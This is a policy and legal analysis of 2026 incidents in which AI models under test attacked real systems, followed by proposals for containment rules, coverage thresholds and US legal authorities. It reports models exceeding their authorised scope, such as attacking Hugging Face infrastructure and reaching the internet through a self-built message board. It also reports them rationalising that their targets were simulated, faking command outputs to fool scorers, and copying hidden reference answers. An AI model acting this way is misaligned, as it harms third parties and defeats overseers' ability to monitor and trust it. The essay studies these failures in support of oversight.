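Much of the evidence supports them. People at OpenAI saw the warning signs and let the tests continue. People at Anthropic and Irregular told models they had no internet access when in fact they did. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked, and it thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped too. The developers had turned off the models' safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when it ran them with the software and instructions its customers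 get.

The argument is weaker as an account of what the models did. Woodward and Rogoyski, who relied on OpenAI's July disclosure and press coverage, write that the models did what they were instructed to do, and they describe a system "without any representation of its operator's intent". METR's report, published in late August, contradicts both points for the Hugging Face case. The instructions ruled out every route except the specified flaw. The agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, and a few raised ethical doubts, but METR found only one that refused to take part for that reason, and none tried to alert a human.

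AISI's incident is also hard to explain as a failure of isolation. It is fair to blame the people who chose to connect the models to the internet with filters off. But if that choice counts as a failure of "containment", the term covers every decision people make about a model, and a regulator can no longer use it to identify which decisions to control.

### The case for blaming the models

Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed everything around them was simulated. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that by the end of August the company was describing a "failure of operational security" while admitting that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September it concluded that the models had shown two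 kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning (explaining away signs that the targets were real) and recklessness (continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm).

The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had described the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the target was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these hints raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but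 hardly changed the share in which it went ahead. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic replayed edited fragments of a run that had already gone wrong and relied on other models to grade most of the results. It was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. But a company has little to gain from finding that its model is worse than it first announced, which makes the September conclusion more credible than the July one.

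The models reacted differently to similar faults in their surroundings. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept going, whereas the internal research model stopped. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when it replayed the internal model's run, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. A later experiment gives better evidence that the models differ. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Since all three were tested in the same environment, the difference must come from the models.

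The two explanations are therefore compatible. Poor isolation explains how most of the models reached real systems, and misalignment explains why they attacked them. The law can hold the developer responsible for both, because it runs the training as well as the test environment. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer into its submission, and the training process reinforced this. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

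### Matching the rule to the cause

A rule has to apply at the stage when the danger arises, and this differs by cause.

| Cause | Rules that address it | When they have to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Screening of customers, limits on access and release | When outsiders get access |
| Failed containment | Standards for isolating and monitoring tests and internal use | Before the first test with safeguards off |
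| Misalignment | Duties to evaluate behaviour, investigate incidents and keep the means to stop a model | From training until the developer retires the model |

Misuse can largely be dealt with at release, because a person must get access to a model before misusing it. Stolen weights are the main exception. No outsider misused a model in any of the 2026 test incidents, so screening customers would not have prevented them.

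A rule that applied only at release would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind it. Such a rule might even increase the danger. Anthropic's incidents took place in the cyber tests it regularly runs before a release, and a law that requires pre-release testing will lead to more of these tests. A legislature that requires dangerous tests should also regulate how developers carry them out. In an August letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for such regulation, including federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for evaluations of frontier models.

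The incidents suggest several requirements for a containment standard. Someone should check every route to the internet before a test begins, which Anthropic says would have helped to expose the problem sooner. The instructions should state which systems are in scope. Isolation should not depend on one piece of software, because OpenAI's agents found new flaws in their isolation software after the company had repaired the first. The standard should also bind contractors. Irregular built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases, and Meta blamed it for a fifth, so one firm's mistakes can affect several developers. Anthropic now sets conditions that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, but a private contract protects only the developer that insists on it. The standard should also cover government laboratories, as AISI's experience shows.

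These rules would have to cover internal use as well as formal tests. OpenAI's agents first built a message board in May, during training, and reached the internet from there. A standard limited to cyber evaluations would not have covered this behaviour, because one of the tasks that started it was filling in a spreadsheet.

Rules about misalignment are needed even if developers isolate their models better, because some tests need a live internet connection to be realistic and a useful model will eventually need access to real systems. But regulators can't simply require that a model be aligned, because nobody can reliably measure alignment. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how Mythos 5 would behave, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A law can more realistically require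 a developer to test for known kinds of misbehaviour, investigate each serious incident and add what it learns to its tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

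OpenAI had the means to stop its model. It stopped the tests soon after it looked into the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work on the model's family, although it found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes a model resisting shutdown. OpenAI had failed earlier, when staff decided on 27 June to let the run continue and when nobody noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until after the damage. A duty to keep the means to stop a model should therefore include live monitoring, a list of every running copy, and a named person with the authority and the obligation to halt a test when an alert comes in.

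Monitoring has to rely on records that the model cannot influence. METR found faked command outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials aimed at fooling the scorer. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs its own monitors use. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation also persuaded the monitor. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. An inspector should ask which kind of monitor a developer uses and whether it was switched on during the tests.

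## Deciding which models the rules cover

A law on testing, containment or reporting has to define the models it covers. Lawmakers and officials use four criteria: the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, and designation by an official. Computation and revenue are fairly easy to establish but are poor measures of danger. A capability test measures danger directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

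| Law or order | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
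| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified threshold for cyber capability | None | Voluntary |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. Pozza, Scott and White give the starting date for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* does so for Illinois.

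### Training compute

In these laws, compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is appealing because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

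A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per weight.

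Suppose a developer plans a model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. The model would reach California's threshold if the developer used nearly 56 trillion tokens, or if it spent another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on later training.

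The formula counts only the weights that a model uses for each token, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A model with a trillion weights that used 50 billion for each token would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the same data, which is below both thresholds. The formula fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model uses computation to attempt tasks before the algorithm adjusts any weights. The state laws count "reinforcement learning" towards the total but do not specify whether those attempts are included.

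A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and the laws rely on this. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The EU rules are in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left these articles unchanged.

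The thresholds have different legal effects. In California, a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, even if it is harmless. In the EU, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but must supply the evidence. The Commission also treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model generates language, images or video.

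Compute thresholds cover the companies that can afford the largest training runs but miss small models that are unusually good at hacking. They may also miss a large model built only for hacking, because the state laws and the AI Act both require a covered model to be general-purpose.

These compute thresholds become less accurate over time. More models cross them each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the EU threshold, the 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less compute, so some dangerous models will fall below the thresholds.

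Outsiders cannot easily check which models exceed a compute threshold. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at "only a handful", which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count of about 30 by January. Epoch AI includes only models whose compute it can estimate, so the true number could be higher. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold therefore needs the power to demand training records.

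The laws provide for updates, but California's process is slower than the EU's. By 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can make the change, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

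### Developer revenue

Under the state laws, any company that trains a frontier model has some duties, and a "large frontier developer" has more, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test spares small companies the cost of the additional duties, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding them by using a small subsidiary. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer knows each January whether the additional duties apply.

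But revenue is a poor measure of both danger and resources. A new laboratory may raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. A company whose sales jump in March does not become a large developer until the following January. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law itself, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. The dollar figure is also fixed, so inflation and a growing AI market will bring more companies over it even if their models don't change.

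New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, which is less closely tied to a laboratory's real resources. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the change narrowed the group of developers with additional duties. The original act also had a $5 million test for models with capabilities similar to those of a larger model. This test could have covered distillation, in which a developer cheaply trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The current text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. The omission matters for cyber risk because distillation can give an ability that was expensive to develop to a model far below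 the compute threshold.

### Official designation

An official who can designate individual models can cover those that a numerical threshold misses. The European Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider criteria that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and market reach. It presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria could let the Commission designate a small model with exceptional hacking ability, although they do not mention cyber capability by name.

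A developer cannot be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, but it can read the criteria and prepare its arguments. If it has new reasons, it can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. Designation should stay useful longer than a fixed number, since officials can respond to each new model. But they have to know about the model and have the staff to assess it. A model that a company uses quietly, or that an unknown laboratory releases without warning, could do harm before they act.

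### The classified capability threshold

Executive Order 14409 combines designation with a classified capability test. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, then decides whether a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a "covered frontier model".

A capability test can cover dangerous models regardless of their size or their developer's size, and exempt large models that are harmless. It misses abilities that the testers fail to bring out. It also ages differently from a compute threshold. As models improve, a fixed capability threshold will cover most new ones, but this is a fault only if defenders have improved as well, because an attack doesn't become less dangerous when more models can carry it out.

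Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. But the order does not let the agency demand a model, so without the developer's cooperation it can test only models it can already obtain, such as those on public sale.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A realistic test may contain unpatched flaws or working attack code, and describing the test in detail could show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. And officials can adjust a secret threshold quickly when a new model changes what is possible.

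These reasons apply mainly to the test material. They are a much weaker defence of keeping the whole framework secret, which the White House has said it will do, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review these models before release, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether that model will face review.

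Lawyers who advise developers make similar criticisms. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities" and requires officials to share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered but sets no deadline for the answer. Without a published standard or an open record, a developer has little basis for contesting the result. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the government could widen or narrow the category without telling the public.

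Uncertainty about which side of the threshold a model is on matters to a company planning a launch, even though the order imposes no duties on developers. Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model a strong candidate for export controls, and the June directive to Anthropic showed how quickly such controls can take a model off the market.

### A public screen beside classified tests

De Mooy proposes publishing a simple screening threshold and keeping the detailed tests secret. She takes the idea from export controls. For decades the US government has published limits on things such as encryption key length and chip performance, so companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials would publish a compute or capability threshold that triggers a review. They would also state, in unclassified form, which kinds of capability lead to designation,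 what evidence the NSA needs and how its director decides.

The proposal would remove most of the uncertainty without weakening security much, but the analogy with export controls is imperfect. An engineer can read the length of an encryption key off a specification, but a developer cannot be sure how well a model will hack until the model has been trained and tested. If the public screen uses compute, developers can predict the result, but the screen will miss small dangerous models. A capability screen would catch those models, but developers would learn the result only after training and testing.

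Officials could use both, sending to the classified tests any model above a published compute line and any smaller model that reached a published score on an open cyber benchmark. They would have to replace the benchmark often, because models now master new ones within months. De Mooy treats compute as a screen rather than a definition of risk, and wants officials to have the authority to update the criteria. Under her scheme, a model that passed the screen would only face a test, so a mistake in the screen would delay a developer but would not by itself restrict its model.

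### Fine-tuning, added tools and internal models

All of these definitions assume a finished model with one developer. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, breaks that assumption. The state laws add the compute for later training to the original total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its own training into stages. The laws are less clear when a second company does the later training. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train an open-weight model, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ to teach it to write exploits. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Neither company has done so, and the rules may therefore cover the model but neither of its developers. The definition in the Illinois General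 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is looser, and a court might read it to include the second company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a provider.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model does while using little compute. A capability test can detect the change, but only if someone tests the new version. Executive Order 14409 does not specify when a modified model needs a new determination.

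Added tools cause a similar problem, because they can make a model far more capable without changing its weights. No limit on training compute would catch the very small, tool-assisted model in Riegler and colleagues' experiment. The EU's designation criteria do include the tools a model can use. De Mooy would go further, assessing whole systems of agents and holding accountable both whoever assembles them and whoever trained the model. That would match the risk better, but it could cover thousands of ordinary businesses that connect a model to their own software. A narrower remedy is to test each model with the strongest tools an attacker could plausibly obtain.

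These rules are hardest to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The state laws cover such models best, because they apply to a developer from the start of training and require its safety framework to address risks from internal use. OpenAI's internal research model, which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, would have been a frontier model under California's law if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. But some duties begin only when a developer "deploys" a model, and giving it to a contractor for evaluation does not count as deployment.

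The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that its developer never intends to sell appears to fall outside it. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a sealed test that accidentally leaks onto the internet probably would not count as such testing. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask about a model still in development, but the 30 days of government access run up to a planned release to trusted partners, so the period never begins if the developer plans no release.

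## Finding a power in existing US law

A US official who wants to test, license or halt a model must find a law that already allows it or wait for Congress to pass one. Finding one mostly means reading statutes closely to work out what conditions must hold before an official can use them, whom they bind, what they allow and when they expire. Existing law gives the government useful powers to collect information and to set terms for its own purchases, but no clear power to forbid the release of a model inside the United States.

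### What a president can do alone

Courts still judge claims of presidential power using a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman's claim fell into the weakest category. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had refused. A later statute contained a seizure procedure, but Truman had not followed it, and his lawyers told the Court it was too cumbersome for the crisis.

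An executive order binds only officials, so it cannot by itself require developers to get a licence, and a developer that released a model without the president's permission would break no law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that President Trump could not lawfully have put a licence requirement in Executive Order 14409 without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one. The article predicts that courts would immediately block any permit scheme that lacks even an arguable statutory basis.

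Government lawyers might reply that Congress has been silent about AI licences, since it has neither passed nor rejected the bills now before it. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, in which the Supreme Court let a president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute authorised it. The Court inferred from related statutes that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such a crisis. But in February 2026 the Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow", which makes it a poor basis for regulating a domestic industry and much weaker than a statute would be.

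### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the president several ways to steer private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the main ones. Under Title I, he can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Under Title III, he can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. Under Title VII, he can demand information from anyone when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act.

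The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, which helps a government that wants to use the Act to prevent AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Presidents also interpret the term broadly. In 2026 Trump found that gas facilities and power lines were essential to national defence, and the Energy Department used the Act to fund them. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that $42 million went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These payments are weak precedent for regulation, because a company that receives money has no reason to challenge the president's finding in court.

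Title I is better suited to making companies supply something than to stopping them from supplying it. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted more access to a model, whereas a safety regulator would usually want to restrict access.

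For stopping a model's release, the most useful part of Title I of the Defense Production Act is the power to allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to bar exports of scarce masks and gloves without its approval, which was in effect a licence requirement. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A trained model is hard to call scarce, because its developer can copy the weights at almost no cost. The computing capacity needed to run it may well be scarce, so an order allocating that capacity would fit the statute better.

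Most of the DPA's powers are also temporary. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the bill the House passed included a DPA extension, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that Trump signed it on 2 September. Unless Congress acts again, these powers will lapse within days.

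The powers have lapsed before. They expired in October 2025, and Congress did not restore them until November. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four permanent sections that survive a lapse, including the one on voluntary agreements between companies, which gives participants some protection from antitrust law. Developers could use it to agree on common testing rules. The information power is not on the list, but under its own text it continues for two years after the Act ends, so the government could argue that it survives too.

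A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would also limit the president's use of the Title I priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A new subcommittee would study AI among other technologies. The bill would make Title I harder to use on AI, although a president could still declare an emergency over cyberattacks.

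### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report to the government. Section 4.2 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), known as Executive Order 14110, applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These models had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to prevent this.

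The order told the Commerce Secretary to require three kinds of information from these companies: their training plans and the security around training, who held the model weights and how those holders protected them, and the results of safety tests, including any on finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in theoretical capacity, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

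The order required companies to report information, but it did not require particular tests or let officials block a release. This made it easier to defend, because the DPA expressly allows the government to ask for information. A developer could still have argued that officials may ask only for what they need to administer the DPA, and that its safety tests had nothing to do with defence production. The order justified the reports as a way to help ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure.

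The Act also allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. This is a fairly good basis for asking about training plans and computing clusters, but a weaker one for asking whether a model is dangerous. No court had ruled on the order when Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another president could issue a similar order as long as the Act's power to collect information remains in force.

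Enforcement would be a problem, however. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, which is negligible for a leading developer. H.R. 7688 would raise it to $100,000. Wilful refusal is also punishable by up to a year in prison, and that threat to individual executives may matter more than the fine.

The information power includes inspecting a company's premises and property. An official might argue that running tests on a model counts as inspection. The 2023 order did not rely on this argument. It would be harder to make than the case for requiring written reports, because the government would be producing new information rather than collecting what the company already had.

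### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual legal basis for economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, using "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". The DPA, by contrast, does not explicitly mention licences.

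The 2023 order also used IEEPA. It relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. IEEPA suited these rules well because both the customer and the suspected threat were foreign.

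The statute fits foreign AI threats much better than domestic ones. A president could plausibly use it against the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who misused Anthropic's coding agent, or to restrict American dealings with a foreign developer. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a far harder case, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests and the threat did not originate abroad. A rule stopping an American company from offering its model to Americans would also need a foreign interest in the transaction. Government lawyers might find one in a foreign shareholder or supplier, since the statute's phrase "any interest" is broad, but they would be stretching a law about foreign threats to cover a domestic product.

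IEEPA also has exceptions. In 2020 two federal courts blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, partly because the statute does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Congress later avoided that problem by passing a separate law to force TikTok's sale. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are also "informational materials".

The Supreme Court's most important recent ruling on IEEPA is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the statute to tax imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that IEEPA did not authorize these tariffs because the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. "Regulate" is one of nine actions listed in the relevant clause, and none of the other eight raises revenue.

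This reasoning still leaves room for some AI controls. Blocking or prohibiting a foreign transaction is on the list of nine, and the Court described those actions as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An order barring foreign access to a dangerous model would be much closer to the statute's text than a tariff was. A levy on that access to raise money would have the same problem as Trump's tariffs.

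Export controls now rest on a separate statute, which the Commerce Department used for its June directive to Anthropic.

### Government purchasing

The federal government can also set conditions as a customer. The procurement statutes let the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and agencies put the resulting terms into contracts. A contract for a cyber-capable model could require the developer to report incidents, isolate its tests properly and let CAISI test each version. If the developer broke these terms, the agency could end the contract and, in serious cases, bar the company from future ones.

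Presidents have already used this power to influence how models behave. In July 2025 Trump signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. After Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can also affect contractors that use its products. Anthropic challenged this in court. The government was trying to remove restrictions on a model, but it could use the same purchasing power to demand stronger ones.

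The main limit on federal contract conditions is that a developer can refuse to sell to the government. An unpopular condition would therefore have the least effect on companies with large private sales, and none on a company without federal contracts. The condition must also relate to purchasing. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's rule that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they thought the procurement statute did not allow such a broad public health measure. A requirement to test a model the government is buying would be easy to justify, but it would be harder to justify making a contractor get federal approval before it releases any model to anyone.

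### CISA's directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue "binding operational directives" only to federal civilian agencies, not to private companies, the military or the intelligence agencies.

A directive can still remove a product from much of the government. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security, which issued the directives before CISA existed, ordered agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. CISA could similarly order agencies to stop using an AI model. It could also give agencies less time to patch flaws, because attackers now use AI to exploit flaws faster. But banning a model from agencies would not stop the developer from selling it to everyone else, so this power is suited to protecting federal networks rather than regulating AI companies.

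### The Federal Trade Commission Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much wider reach. Section 5 of its statute forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and applies to most businesses, including AI developers. Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file reports about their business. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions.

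Deception is the easier case for the FTC to make against a developer. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test for dangerous behaviour but doesn't, the FTC can treat the statement as misleading without deciding how dangerous the model is. Some state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, which could give the FTC more statements to check.

An unfairness case is harder to make. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A consumer protection law applies awkwardly to an attack on a company that never bought the model. The commission has also retreated from one broad theory of unfairness. Earlier commissioners had treated it as unfair for Rytr to offer an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, but in December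 2025 the commission cancelled its order against the company.

Even if the FTC wins a case, it may get less than it wants. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make a model "safe" could be thrown out for the same reason. A company also usually pays no civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, although it may pay one if it later violates an FTC order.

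### How courts read broad wording

Some of these statutes contain broad phrases that an agency might cite to claim more power. Under a rule from the 1984 *Chevron* case, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's expertise, and Congress can still give an agency discretion in clear terms, but the court decides where that discretion ends.

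The major questions doctrine makes broad readings of existing statutes even harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that the doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" for actions of extraordinary economic and political significance. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2023 to stop President Biden from cancelling student loans under a law that let the government "waive or modify" loan rules.

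The six justices in the tariff case majority disagreed about the doctrine, so it was not the basis for the Court's decision. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it and said emergency statutes were no exception. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented because they believed Congress had clearly authorised tariffs. Because only three justices supported the statement about emergency statutes, it is not binding precedent, although a lower court may find it persuasive.

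### Testing an AI licence against an old statute

If the Commerce Department required its approval for the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would rely on the power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) to allocate materials, services and facilities. The department would argue that access to a powerful model is a service, that unrestricted access threatens critical infrastructure, and that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence.

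The department would have some good arguments. The Act explicitly gives the president wide discretion, and FEMA's 2020 rule is a precedent for requiring approval. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court distinguished IEEPA from a trade statute that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", so it treats such wording as important.

Under *Loper Bright*, however, a judge would not defer to the department on what "allocate" means. The word usually means dividing a limited supply among people who need it. FEMA was keeping scarce masks for American hospitals, whereas Commerce would be deciding whether a product was safe enough for anyone to have. The president's discretion over whether an allocation is necessary does not settle whether a safety licence is an allocation. The requirement to find scarcity would make the department's reading even harder to accept.

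The major questions doctrine would add to these difficulties, because the department would be claiming control over a huge industry under a 1950 law that no president had used to license AI models. Congress is debating bills that would create such powers, which suggests that many of its members do not think the government already has them. This is limited evidence, though, since legislators sometimes write a new law to confirm or clarify an existing power.

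The tariff votes are an imperfect guide to how the justices would decide. All three dissenters joined the Court's 2022 decision in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which used the major questions doctrine to limit climate regulation. They might be less willing to support a domestic licence than a tariff, which involved foreign trade. Justice Kagan dissented in 2022 and has often read safety and environmental statutes more generously, so she might be more sympathetic to Commerce than she was to Trump. Commerce would probably still lose. Developers could ask a court to suspend the rule during the case, so the government might lose the benefit of acting quickly.

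A narrower rule would have a better chance. If the department asked the same developers only for their training plans and security measures, it could rely on an express power to collect information and would not be deciding who may sell a model.

### Existing powers by task

The table includes export controls because they contain an express licensing power.

| Power | Inform | Test | License | Halt | Punish |
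| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, while the power lasts | Arguable, as a form of inspection | Probably not | Doubtful outside a real shortage | Small fines, or up to a year in prison |
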